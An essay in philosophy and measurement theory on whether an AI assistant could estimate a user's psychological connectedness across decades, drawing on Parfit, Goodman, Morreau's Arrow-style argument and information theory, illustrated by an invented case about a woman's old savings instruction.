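# Measuring psychological connectedness: can an AI estimate how much of a person carries over from one time to another?

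## What psychological connectedness is and why an AI might estimate it

Psychological connectedness is the degree to which direct psychological links hold between a person at one time and the same person at another. Such links include remembering a childhood holiday and still believing at fifty what one believed at thirty. The concept belongs to the philosophy of personal identity, which asks what makes someone the same person over the years. Its standard form comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit thought the degree of connectedness bears on how much reason people have to care about their distant future, whether an old man still deserves punishment for a crime he committed when young, and how far a promise binds its maker decades later.

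The practical question now also arises for AI assistants that remember their users. An assistant that acts for someone over decades will have a record of their wishes from several periods of their life, and some of those wishes will conflict. If connectedness should affect how much each wish counts, the assistant has to estimate it.

### Parfit's definitions

Parfit starts from John Locke's suggestion that memory of past experiences makes someone the same person over time, and adds other connections besides memory. A direct connection holds when someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or still has an earlier belief, desire or any other psychological feature.

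Connectedness is "the holding of particular direct psychological connections". It can hold to any degree. There might be several thousand connections between a person today and the same person yesterday, or only one, though how to count them is a separate problem. In an earlier essay, *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit let connections vary in strength as well as in number.

Parfit calls connectedness strong when there are enough direct connections. He concedes that nobody can say exactly how many are enough, but he considers it sufficient if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. This threshold is based on people in general and doesn't account for what is usual for the individual. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

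An example with invented numbers shows why he needs both concepts. Suppose nearly everyone has at least 1,000 direct connections with themselves the day before, so 500 are enough for strong connectedness. A woman who has 900 connections with herself yesterday is strongly connected to that self, and the same may be true of every two consecutive days in the past twenty years. But she may have only 60 connections left with herself twenty years ago.

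Strong connectedness is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z. Identity is transitive: if Bertie is Bertrand Russell, and Russell is the author of *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie is that author. Parfit uses himself to show that strong connectedness is different. Most adults have many memories of the previous day, but he had few memories of his experiences of twenty years before. He was still the same person, so identity cannot consist in strong connectedness. It can consist in continuity, which needs only a chain of strong connections from each day to the next, however little the first and last days share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* adds that continuity has to be all-or-nothing, since otherwise it could not settle whether someone has persisted.

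An assistant looking for a weight needs connectedness instead, because only connectedness varies. Continuity holds across nearly every actual life, so it would give every earlier and later self the same score. The "at least half" threshold is of little use here either. Johan Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, repeats an objection by the philosopher Anthony Brueckner that it is hard to see why half should be special. Gustafsson adds that a threshold may suit an account of identity, which is all-or-nothing, but is much less suited to an account of what matters, which should come in degrees.

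### The right kind of cause

Two mental states can match without one having come from the other. Parfit gives the example of a climber who hears his companion shout something just before he falls and is knocked unconscious. The companion later tells him what the shout was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing it. But people never remember their last few experiences before being knocked unconscious, so the apparent memory must come from what the companion told him. Parfit concludes that it is not a real memory of the shout, because a real memory has to depend on the experience in the normal way.

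This is the narrow reading of the causal condition, on which a link counts only if it has its normal cause. For memory, that cause includes the continued existence of the brain. On the wide reading, any reliable cause is enough, and on the widest, any cause is enough. Parfit uses an analogy with artificial eyes to argue that the two wider readings are better. If a device gave a blind person visual experiences that depended reliably on the objects in front of them, we might refuse to call this seeing, but it would be just as good.

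The climber's case becomes routine for an assistant with a long archive. Each time the assistant shows its user an old photograph with a caption, it may do what the companion did, and the user may later "remember" an evening that the archive supplied. On the narrow reading, the user has still forgotten the evening and no connection exists. On the wide reading, whether a connection exists depends on how accurate the archive is. On the widest reading, the assistant has just created one. Anyone estimating connectedness therefore has to state which reading they use, and on the narrow and wide readings they need to find out where a memory came from as well as whether the person has it.

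Even on the narrow reading, Parfit allows that continuity of character survives radical change if the change has a normal cause, such as growing older, responding to experience or deliberate effort, but not if it comes from direct tampering with the brain. A person who slowly turns from a radical into a conservative therefore keeps continuity of character but still loses direct connections.

Parfit argues that losing connectedness matters even if continuity survives. If in two days you would remember only what happens tomorrow, the overlapping chain of memories would be unbroken, but most people would still regret losing every memory of their past life. Someone could also stop loving everyone they now love without any break in continuity. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and he finds no argument for ranking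 one above the other. Some philosophers deny that this relation is what matters. Richard Swinburne, whom Parfit quotes, saw no value in such continuity in itself. Gustafsson argues that no purely psychological version of the view is plausible, and that any workable version must also require the continued existence of a brain.

### Why an assistant would need a weight

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences change for many different reasons. Adolescents are unusually sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older adults place more value on emotional stability and close relationships. People plan to wait for a larger reward, then take the smaller one when the moment arrives. Hunger and scarcity temporarily change what people want. After a hard choice, people often come to value the option they chose more than they did before. Only some of these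 shifts look like a change in the person, and wanting different things while hungry is not one of them.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that if someone's preferences change because they learned something, an assistant can aim at what they would want if better informed. That approach fails when the change comes from drift, a deliberate decision to become different, or a transformative experience, because neither the old preferences nor the new ones are then better informed. One response is to treat the person as a series of time-slices and combine the preferences of all of them, which requires deciding how to weight past, present and future slices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also report an objection to this: a person is a practical unity who plans and acts across time, and a set of weighted time-slices leaves that out. They would rather align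 an assistant with the norms of its role, meaning what a good assistant would do. That assistant would still have to decide between conflicting instructions the same person gave twenty years apart.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that people facing choices such as whether to adopt a child should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values. This requires a rule for how much weight each self gets, and connectedness is one candidate for that weight. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) presents an ethical theory, covering both people and AIs, that uses connectedness as the weight.

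An assistant that learns from its user gives some weight to the user's values at different times, even if no one chooses the weights. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model an assistant that updates its estimate of the user's values, M, from the user's current values, V, by the rule M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t), where λ is the learning rate. This rule gives values from k updates before the latest a weight of λ(1 − λ)^k. With one update a year and λ = 0.1, the latest values get a tenth of the total weight and those from twenty years earlier get about a hundredth. Future values get no weight, which Tomašev and colleagues point out is true of any system that learns only from past preferences. In their simulations, strong anchoring to past preferences leaves users stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances, although the researchers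 concede that the model assumes society is always moving in the right direction.

That rule weights selves by age alone. Weighting them by connectedness would give different results when people change unevenly over time. For example, a woman who had a religious conversion last spring may share less with who she was two years ago than her neighbour shares with who he was fifteen years ago.

Parfit gives some support for using connectedness this way, though less than it first appears. He argues that people may rationally care less about a part of their future to which they are less connected, but this is only a permission, and it is for the person whose future it is. He also thought great imprudence should be criticized, and because he could no longer call all of it irrational, he proposed to treat it as morally wrong. An assistant that neglected a user's old age because the connections were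 weak would be contributing to the kind of imprudence Parfit wanted to condemn on moral grounds.

In Parfit's best-known example, a young nineteenth-century Russian with socialist ideals will inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and asks her to regard the man who has lost these ideals as merely a later self. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she may plausibly believe that he cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to someone who, in a sense, no longer exists. But Parfit also says that weaker connectedness plausibly weakens a commitment for the person who made it. Weak connectedness can therefore be a reason to set aside an old wish, because the present person has moved on from it, or a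 reason to uphold it, because the present person has no standing to cancel it. An AI assistant that has accepted an instruction of this kind is in the wife's position. Even with an accurate measure of connectedness, it would still need a principle for deciding whether to follow the old wish or the new one.

Not every past wish needs a weight. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, like wanting to swim when the moon rises if one still feels like it then. Others disappear because the person came to reject the ideal behind them, and Parfit finds it plausible that one can rationally ignore these. The hard cases are desires that faded without such a change of mind. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, even if he should later want something else, and he lost this desire without ever deciding that poetry mattered less. An assistant would have to sort the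 wishes in its archive into these kinds before using connectedness to weight any of them.

### Ana's two futures

In an invented case, Ana is 50, and her assistant has twenty years of her messages, diary entries, calendars, bank statements and answers to its occasional questions. At 30, when she was a nurse and a union organiser, she told the assistant to set aside part of her salary every month, give the money to a free clinic when she turned 60, and refuse if she ever asked for it back. She is now a hospital manager and is asking for the money back.

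Ana must also decide whether to go abroad to run a chain of private hospitals or return to nursing in the town where she grew up. Each path leads to a different Ana at 70, and the two would want different things done with her savings and house now. "Earlier self" and "later self" here mean only Ana at an earlier or later time. She is one human being throughout, and she is the assistant's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts.

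The assistant has two kinds of estimate to make. To estimate the connectedness between Ana at 30 and Ana at 50, it compares data from both ages, so the estimate is retrospective. The connectedness between Ana at 50 and either woman of 70 requires a prospective estimate, a forecast about someone who does not exist yet and may never exist. The assistant's own advice may influence which of the two women Ana becomes and what she wants along the way.

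The AI cannot work out how connected Ana is between ages 30 and 70 from its estimates for 30 to 50 and 50 to 70, because connectedness is not transitive. After she goes back to nursing, Ana may have more in common with the young organiser she once was than she did as a hospital manager. It is unclear whether this makes her more connected to her younger self, because Parfit defines connectedness in terms of beliefs and desires that continue, and a conviction that lapsed for twenty years and then returned did not continue in any ordinary sense.

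### What a measurement would have to achieve

Nobody can observe connectedness directly, so the assistant must rely on proxies, measurements that stand in for it. If Ana answered the same questions about her values at 30 and at 50, the overlap between her answers could be a proxy for values that persisted. A diary entry in which she describes an old experience unprompted could be a proxy for memory.

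Proxies can fail in two ways. One is low reliability, where reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is not random error. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) shows how much people's answers can vary over a short time, even on serious moral questions. More than 400 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with six of the comparisons repeated twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard. So if Ana's answers to similar questions at 30 and at 50 differ in 15 cases out of 100, the assistant has no good evidence that her values have changed. It would have to ask her the same questions twice within a short period to see how much of the difference appears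 then. Even that would not isolate random error, because some participants seem to have really changed how they decided, considering fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on.

Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Software could compare the wording of Ana's messages at 30 and at 50 and return nearly the same score every time. That score would be highly reliable, but it might mostly reflect her move from a ward to an office.

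A figure for connectedness must pass three tests before the assistant lets it influence what happens to the clinic's money. First, it must be well defined, meaning that all the facts about Ana at two times would determine how connected she is across them, or at least which of two later selves is closer. Second, it must be stable across elicitation methods, which are ways of drawing out a preference or value, such as ratings, choices, interviews or observing behaviour. If Ana's ratings put the nurse of 70 closer to her and her choices put the executive closer, the assistant has no reason yet to prefer either result. Third, it must be hard to game, where gaming means changing what the AI observes in order to change its estimate, without the corresponding change in the person. If the assistant gives less weight to an old instruction when connectedness is low, Ana, who wants her money, has a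 motive to write and answer like someone who has little in common with the young organiser.

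## Whether many psychological connections add up to one number

To count the psychological connections between Ana at 30 and Ana at 50, an assistant would first have to know where one connection ends and the next begins. It could then list them all and report the total. Parfit writes of "several thousand" direct connections from one day to the next, which suggests that connections can be counted this way.

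### Counting connections

Suppose the assistant lists ten beliefs that Ana held at 30. At 50 she still holds nine of them, but no longer believes that nurses should have a say in how their hospital is run, so she has kept 90% of her beliefs. The assistant could instead list the lost belief as fifty separate beliefs about matters such as rotas, pay, discipline and new equipment, all of which she has dropped. She would then have kept nine of 59 beliefs, or 15%, although only the list has changed. Intentions have the same problem. Her plan to save for the clinic could count as one intention, or as 240 if the assistant counts a separate intention for each monthly payment over twenty years.

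In an endnote to his "at least half" rule, Parfit concedes that there are many ways to count connections and that the rule would need expanding. The rule compares one person's total with the total in nearly every actual life, which partly reduces the problem because a finer count raises both totals. But it does not necessarily raise them equally. Splitting a belief about hospital management into fifty adds 49 connections for anyone who holds it, and none for someone who has never thought about hospitals.

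A theorem that Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 gives the problem its most general form. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) states it for a finite set of n things in which every subset counts as a property, so that two things share a property when some subset contains both. Every pair of different things then shares exactly 2^(n−2) properties. This is because a subset containing both things may include or leave out each of the remaining n − 2, which allows 2^(n−2) subsets. The result is called the "ugly duckling theorem" because, by this count, a duckling resembles a swan as closely as another swan does.

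In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman uses the same arithmetic against the idea that similarity is a matter of shared properties. If the world held only three things, any two of them would belong together to exactly two classes, the pair and the whole trio. If the three were Ana at 30, Ana at 50 and a neighbour, Ana at 30 would have as much in common with the neighbour as with Ana at 50. Goodman argues that counting only important properties doesn't solve the problem, because importance is "a highly volatile matter". Which bags at an airport check-in desk are most alike, for example, depends on who is comparing them and when. A spectator may sort them by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

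A link counts towards connectedness only if the later state came from the earlier one in the right way; similarity alone is not enough. This helps a little, because it excludes the neighbour, whose convictions did not come from Ana, and contrived properties such as "being either Ana at 30 or Ana at 50", which no psychological process keeps in existence. But the fifty beliefs about rotas and pay all persisted or lapsed for ordinary reasons, so the causal condition still leaves open how many links there are.

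The standard principled way to break Watanabe's tie, described by Blumson (2019), comes from David Lewis, who holds that only an elite minority of the countless properties, the "natural" ones, make for resemblance. *Pictures and Properties* instead treats the same conflict as a reason to stop defining resemblance as shared properties divided by total properties. Imafuku weights each property by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, so that simple properties count for more.

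None of these gives an assistant a way to count Ana's convictions. Nobody has a list of the natural properties of a mind, and it is unclear whether "cares about patients" would be one entry or several. Program length has no obvious relation to what matters in a life, since "prefers tea to coffee" is short but matters little. Imafuku's framework also requires someone to choose the value of a parameter, which he compares to temperature. At one extreme only the shortest program counts, and at the other all programs count equally and Watanabe's tie returns.

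### Which connections count for more

In his endnote, Parfit suggests that distinctive connections, which differ from person to person, should have more importance than others. All English speakers share a vast number of memories of how to speak English, and these do little to link anyone to a particular earlier self. In a later note, he says that a psychological account of identity should not appeal at all to undistinctive continuities, such as remembering how to walk and run.

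The score depends heavily on whether undistinctive links count a little or not at all. Suppose Ana had 10,000 undistinctive links and 100 distinctive ones at 30, and by 50 she has kept all of the undistinctive links and 40 of the distinctive ones. She has kept 99.4% if all links count equally, but 40% if only distinctive links count. With equal counting, nearly everyone would score close to 100% across any stretch of adult life, and the assistant would learn nothing from the figure.

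Weighting connections by distinctiveness resembles the measure of shared information in information theory, which gives more credit to a match that would be surprising by chance. But the weight of a connection then depends on other people. If a belief in strong unions is common among nurses in Ana's town and rare among hospital executives abroad, her unchanged belief would connect her more closely to her younger self once she emigrated and the assistant compared her with her new colleagues. Distinctiveness can also miss what is central to a person. Most parents love their children, so this love is not very distinctive, but few changes would be greater than losing it.

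Parfit also compares kinds of connection directly. He would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character". This preference may not show that character outweighs memory, because the surgery would make his character both different and worse. Someone might dread the surgery because the new character would be obnoxious, and feel differently about an operation that changed them just as much but made them much kinder.

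Max More, in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), gives the component-by-component account that Parfit left out. He ranks memory lowest. He argues that if he acquired all of Winston Churchill's memories but stayed timid and uninterested in politics, only a small part of Churchill would have survived in him. Ordinary beliefs come next, because most are short-lived or have little effect on the rest of the personality. Dispositions, such as caution or generosity, count for more because they last longer. Abilities count for a lot over short periods but less over decades. He ranks values and projects highest. He defines values as desires that many of a person's other desires support, and commitments the person would be very slow to give up. Projects are the long-running plans that organise those values, such as founding a business or, in Ana's case, paying for a clinic.

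Within each kind, More lists five signs that a trait is central: how many other traits depend on it, how many areas of life it affects, how hard it is to change, whether it overrides other traits when they conflict, and whether the person would feel fundamentally changed without it. He also separates what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. He gives the example of an analyst who leaves the CIA to lobby for changes in education. The analyst took both jobs out of the same fear that American society was becoming corrupt, so he has changed much less than his behaviour suggests. Ana's move from union organiser to manager might be similar. If she went into management because she thought managers could do more for nurses, she is pursuing the same value by a different means.

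More says that he has tried to be as precise as the subject allows without "quantitative pseudo-precision", and he attaches no numbers to his ranking. Yet he describes total connectedness as a weighted sum over types of attribute, which requires numbers. If the assistant supplies them by giving more weight to traits that resist change, which More treats as a sign of centrality, the traits a person kept will tend to be the heavily weighted ones. Connectedness will then come out high partly because of how the assistant chose the weights. More also relies on thought experiments about whom one would recognise as the same person to argue for ranking memory last, and other readers may react to them differently. Surveys can show how common each reaction is, but the weights most people favour might not be the right ones for Ana.

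### A weighted average

The simplest version of More's sum is a weighted average. Give each kind of connection a score s between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing of that kind carries over and 1 means that everything does. Give each kind a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. Connectedness is then

c = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄.

We can compare Ana's two possible futures using invented scores for how much of her at 50 would carry over to age 70 in each. On Path A, she becomes the hospital executive abroad and remembers her past well, but her values are rather different. On Path B, she returns to nursing, and in her late sixties an illness destroys most of her memories but leaves her character intact.

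| Kind of connection | Path A: the executive | Path B: the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Intentions | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Values | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Traits | 0.6 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, Path A scores (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.475 and Path B scores 0.50. Other weights give other results:

| Weights for memory, intentions, values, traits | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.50 |
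| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The nurse comes out well ahead under the weights in the middle row, which follow More's view that values matter most and memory little. The weights in the bottom row are closer to Locke's emphasis on memory, and under them the executive is well ahead. If the other three kinds of connection share the remaining weight equally, the executive overtakes the nurse when memory's weight passes about 0.29. So the assistant could know every score exactly and still not know which woman is closer to Ana, because the answer depends on the weights.

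The weights also depend on how one divides the mind into kinds. More points out that projects contain values, and proposes to count only what a project adds beyond those values. Ana's intention to fund the clinic comes from her concern for people who cannot pay, so if the assistant scores the two separately, it counts much of the same fact twice. The problem of the fifty beliefs also arises when dividing the mind into kinds. Splitting values into "political" and "personal" and weighting the resulting five kinds equally would raise the total weight of values from a quarter to two fifths.

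### What the earlier self keeps and what the later self inherits

A score for "how much carries over" could measure either the share of the earlier self that survives or the share of the later self that comes from the earlier one, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The psychologist Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, described objects as sets of features and argued that similarity depends both on the features two objects have in common and on those that only one of them has. One form of his model divides the common features by a total in which the distinctive features can carry different weights:

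similarity = common / (common + α × only in the first + β × only in the second).

Suppose Ana has 100 features at 30 and 250 at 50, and 60 are common to both ages. With α = 1 and β = 0, the result is 60/100 = 0.6, the share of her features at 30 that she still has at 50. With α = 0 and β = 1, it is 60/250 = 0.24, the share of her features at 50 that she already had at 30. Setting both to one half gives a compromise of 60/175, or about 0.34. This version is called the Dice coefficient, and *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments* (2026) uses it to compare pieces of logical arguments.

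More's hopes for his own future show that the two shares can differ widely. He hopes to keep nearly everything he is now while becoming so much wiser and more capable that his present characteristics make up only a small part of the later man. The share he keeps would be close to 1 and the share the later man inherits close to 0, and More would regard this as a success. An assistant that weighted Ana's old wishes by the inherited share would discount them further every time she learned a language or made a friend. The retained share is a better measure of whether what the young Ana cared about still has a place in her life. If she complains that a stranger is running her finances, it matters more how far the present Ana is a product of the young one, and the inherited share is the better measure of that.

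Software often represents things as points in a space and treats nearby points as similar. This method cannot distinguish how similar Ana at 30 is to Ana at 50 from how similar Ana at 50 is to Ana at 30, because the distance is the same in both directions. People's judgements of similarity aren't always symmetric. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) gives the example that people usually expect a portrait to resemble its sitter more than the sitter resembles the portrait. Blumson, in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, argues that measuring similarity by distance and measuring it by shared and unshared properties are logically independent ideas that fit together badly. Parfit writes of numbers of connections, which fits the shared-properties idea.

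### Arrow's theorem applied to Ana

The philosopher Michael Morreau, in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010), doubts that there are right weights for further thought to reveal. He argues against overall similarity, the idea that one thing can be more like a second than a third is, with all respects taken into account. His argument adapts a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, Arrow proved that no procedure for turning individual people's rankings of some alternatives into one collective ranking meets certain conditions that look reasonable. Morreau replaces the voters with respects of similarity. In Ana's case, the four kinds of connection would be the voters, and her possible later selves would be the alternatives. In an article on choosing between scientific theories, Morreau traces the idea of applying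 the theorem to criteria instead of voters back to work from 1954.

The argument has these premises, put here in terms of connectedness:

1. *The overall ranking is complete and transitive.* Of any two later selves, one is at least as connected to Ana as the other. If the nurse is at least as connected as the executive, and the executive at least as connected as a third woman, then the nurse is at least as connected as the third woman.
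2. *Supervenience.* How two later selves compare overall depends only on how they compare in each kind of connection. It does not depend on who they are or on which other later selves are possible.
3. *Dominance.* If one later self is at least as connected to Ana as another in every kind, she is at least as connected overall.
4. *Variety.* There are at least three possible later selves, and the kinds of connection can rank them in any combination of orders. Morreau does not state this as a separate premise, but his proof relies on it.

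These imply that one kind of connection is a dictator, meaning that whenever one later self is ahead of another in that kind, no other kind can put her behind overall. The proof starts with a later self, say the nurse, who comes last in every kind and therefore last overall. It then moves her from last to first in one kind at a time. At each step she must be either last or first overall. If she were in the middle, with the executive below her and a third woman above, the executive could be moved ahead of the third woman in every kind. This wouldn't change how either compares with the nurse, because the nurse is at the very top or bottom of each list. By supervenience, the third woman would still rank above the nurse and the nurse above the executive, but dominance would require the executive to rank at least level with the third woman. So the nurse must jump from last to first overall at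 a single step, and Morreau shows that the kind changed at that step is the dictator.

Counting how many kinds of connection favour each later self does not avoid the problem. Morreau shows this with an old voting paradox. Suppose three later selves rank in the order X, Y, Z by memory; Y, Z, X by values; and Z, X, Y by traits. Then X beats Y on two kinds out of three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so the ranking is circular. Ranking the kinds by importance and using lesser ones only to break ties avoids the circle, but the most important kind then decides every comparison in which it isn't tied, which makes it a dictator in the voting-theory sense.

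The weighted average does neither, so it must break one of the premises, and it breaks supervenience. With the weights that favour memory, the executive leads the nurse by 0.50 to 0.37. If the nurse's memory score rose from 0.15 to 0.55, she would still trail the executive in memory and lead in the other three kinds, as before. Yet her total would rise to 0.57, putting her ahead, because the average depends on how much the later selves differ in each kind as well as on which one is ahead.

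In *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* (2013), Kroedel and Huber apply Arrow's theorem to similarity between possible worlds and conclude that overall similarity cannot rest on rankings alone. It also needs assumptions about how one measures each aspect. Morreau shows that measurements that record the size of differences but have an arbitrary zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius, are not enough. If each kind of connection has its own arbitrary unit, one can multiply every memory score by 1.5, giving the executive 0.9 and the nurse 0.225, without changing any fact about memory. With equal weights, the executive then leads by 0.55 to 0.52, where before she trailed by 0.475 to 0.50. A weighted average therefore needs a rule for how much memory makes up for how much value.

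Morreau finds such rates of exchange hard to believe in. He borrows John Maynard Keynes's example of books bound in red or blue, in morocco or calf leather. Changing a blue morocco binding to blue calf makes it less like a red morocco one, and then changing the colour to red does not restore the original degree of likeness. For people, he asks how much warmer someone would have to become to make up for having become less like you in weight. Rates may be easier to defend for psychological connections. Parfit would rather have amnesia than a new and obnoxious character, which weighs memory against character, and many people could say whether they would give up their memories of one year to keep a friendship or a conviction. But Ana's answers would only give her own rates, based on what she wants to keep, and would not show that her preferences match some further fact about how connected she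 is.

Morreau assumes that similarity has no true zero, because it can "neither accumulate nor be entirely absent", and says that any further investigation should start from that assumption. The assumption looks doubtful for connectedness. A woman who remembers nothing before yesterday has no memory links to her childhood, and links do seem to accumulate. If every kind of connection has a true zero, one can multiply the scores instead of adding them, a possibility Morreau leaves open. The fourth root of the product of Ana's four scores is 0.44 for the executive and 0.41 for the nurse, and changing the unit of memory would multiply both by the same factor, leaving their order intact. But this rule reverses the order given by the equally weighted average, so the choice between adding and multiplying matters as much as the weights do. Multiplication also makes the total zero if any single score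 is zero. Complete amnesia would then leave no connection to the past even in someone whose character was untouched, which few people who agree with More, or with Parfit about the surgery, could accept.

Another reply is that real lives may not supply the variety of ranking combinations that Arrow's proof needs. If intentions always followed values, for instance, some combinations would never occur. The proof also needs at least three candidates, and Ana is choosing between two. Neither point is a strong objection. Ana could also stay where she is, which makes three later selves, and memory loss shows that memory and values can rank later selves in opposite orders. Impossibility results can also hold when variety is limited. Philosophers who study which of two false theories is closer to the truth have found that a result like Arrow's holds there, even though the rankings involved cannot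 combine in every way.

### Choosing weights or doing without a total

An assistant can respond by choosing the weights to suit the decision at hand. Goodman allows that similarity is clear enough when context confines it. In the baggage example, the bags' weight is what matters when the question is which ones will overload the plane. For the decision about the clinic's money, the assistant might put most of the weight on values, because Ana's wish came from them. For the decision about whether to keep boxes of letters and photographs for her old age, it might put most of the weight on memory. Morreau accepts that people may sometimes make up rates of exchange to suit themselves. For example, car enthusiasts and their lawyers could decide how many original parts a rebuilt car must have to count as "Little Bastard", the car James Dean crashed. He denies that a person's identity could depend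 on a ruling like this, but connectedness for a particular purpose is a more modest notion than identity. The drawback is that Ana has no single degree of connectedness to her younger self, only one for each kind of decision. The assistant should also settle the weights before it sees the scores, since anyone who picks them afterwards can often choose weights that give the answer they want.

The assistant could instead try every reasonable set of weights and report the range of results. If each weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the executive's score ranges from 0.37 to 0.55 and the nurse's from 0.32 to 0.67. Depending on the weights, the executive scores up to 0.15 higher than the nurse or up to 0.16 lower, so the assistant cannot say who is closer.

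Two scores can have overlapping ranges and still have a definite order, because both must use the same weights. Suppose the only rule is that memory may not count for more than any other kind of connection. The executive's score can then range from 0.2 to 0.6 and the nurse's from 0.3 to 0.8, but the nurse scores higher under every permitted set of weights, by 0.025 when the weights are equal and by more otherwise. Someone who accepts only More's placing of memory last therefore has an answer for Ana without agreeing on exact weights, although with equal weights a small error in the scores could reverse it. Morreau objects that replacing one uncertain exchange rate with many possible ones brings us no closer to understanding how similarities could add up. That is a fair philosophical objection, but the range is still useful to an assistant because it shows when the answer depends on a choice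 that nobody has justified.

The assistant could also leave the four scores unsummed and compare two later selves only when one is at least as connected as the other in every kind. Suppose that staying on as a manager would give Ana scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.85 and 0.8. That later self scores higher than both the executive and the nurse on all four, so it ranks above them without any weights. The executive and the nurse can't be ranked against each other this way. Morreau thinks that such gaps make this rule, called dominance, too weak a basis for the theories that philosophers have built on overall similarity, but Ana may need much less than those theories do. She would learn more about Path B from "You would keep your values and lose most of your memories" than from "0.50", and she can decide for herself how much that matters.

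A profile is not enough when the assistant has to act for her. Any rule that turns the four scores into one decision about the clinic's money will favour some kinds of connection over others, even if it has no explicit weights. For example, a rule might keep the old instruction in force only while the values behind it survive, however much her memory and temperament have changed. This makes values a dictator in Morreau's sense. That would be a serious fault in a general measure of connectedness, but it may be right for one instruction that came from one set of values. The most defensible procedure is to keep the profile, fix weights only when a particular decision needs them, and check whether other reasonable weights would reverse the result.

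### What scale each use requires

What the assistant can conclude from a total also depends on the total's scale of measurement. An ordinal scale shows only the order of the values. An interval scale also shows the sizes of the differences between them, but its zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another.

| Use of the number | Scale required |
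|---|---|
| Saying which of two later selves is closer to Ana | Ordinal |
| Dropping an old instruction when connectedness falls below an agreed level | Ordinal, with the level marked on the same scale |
| Comparing how much connectedness Ana lost in two different decades | Interval |
| Averaging over futures that are more or less likely | Interval |
| Weighting an earlier self's wishes in proportion to connectedness | Ratio |

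These requirements apply to the total. A weighted average also requires the scores for memory, intentions, values and traits to share a common unit, even if the average is used only to rank later selves.

If a connectedness scale is only ordinal, averaging over uncertain futures can give contradictory rankings. Suppose one path has equal chances of leading to a connectedness of 0.3 or 0.7, and another leads to 0.52 for certain. The certain path looks better, because the uncertain one averages 0.5. But squaring these numbers preserves their order, so on an ordinal scale the squares represent the facts equally well. With squares, the uncertain path looks better, averaging 0.29 against 0.27 for the certain one.

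Proportional weighting is the most demanding use, and the one intended in Hendrycks's *Eigenism* and similar proposals. If connectedness to Ana at 40 is 0.5 and to Ana at 30 is 0.25, her wishes at 40 get twice the weight of her wishes at 30. On an interval scale, one could add 0.5 to both figures without changing what they represent, but the ratio would fall from 2:1 to 4:3. To justify splitting Ana's money 2:1, the assistant would need a true zero and a settled way of counting connections, including whether her lost belief about nurses counts as one belief or fifty.

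## Measuring connectedness as shared information

Information theory measures everything in bits, a unit with a true zero, and it can count fifty overlapping beliefs without counting the same fact fifty times. Hendrycks's *Eigenism* builds on it and gives the most explicit formula for connectedness so far. In his theory, an agent should add up the wellbeing of everyone a choice affects, weighting each individual's wellbeing by how much of the agent's own "pattern" of memories, values and relationships that individual carries. Those individuals include spouses, children and copies of an AI as well as the agent's own later self. This breadth is a problem for anyone who only wants to compare Ana at 30 with Ana at 50.

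### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. If each possible outcome s has probability P(s), the entropy in bits is

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because you already know the result. Suppose half the thirty-year-old nurses in Ana's region think nurses should have a say in how their hospital is run. Learning whether one of these nurses thinks so then gives you 1 bit of information. If 99% of them thought so, you would learn only 0.08 bits on average.

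This helps settle whether Ana's lost belief counts as one belief or fifty. If a nurse's general view determines her answers about rotas, pay and discipline, those answers add no bits once you know the general view. If the fifty answers varied independently and each split evenly between two options, they would come to 50 bits. Real answers would fall in between, and a survey could show where.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable gives about another:

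I(S;R) = H(S) + H(R) − H(S,R),

where H(S,R) is the entropy of the two taken together. Suppose nurses split evenly on the question at both 30 and 50, and 80% of them keep their answer. The earlier and later answers then share 0.28 bits out of a possible 1.

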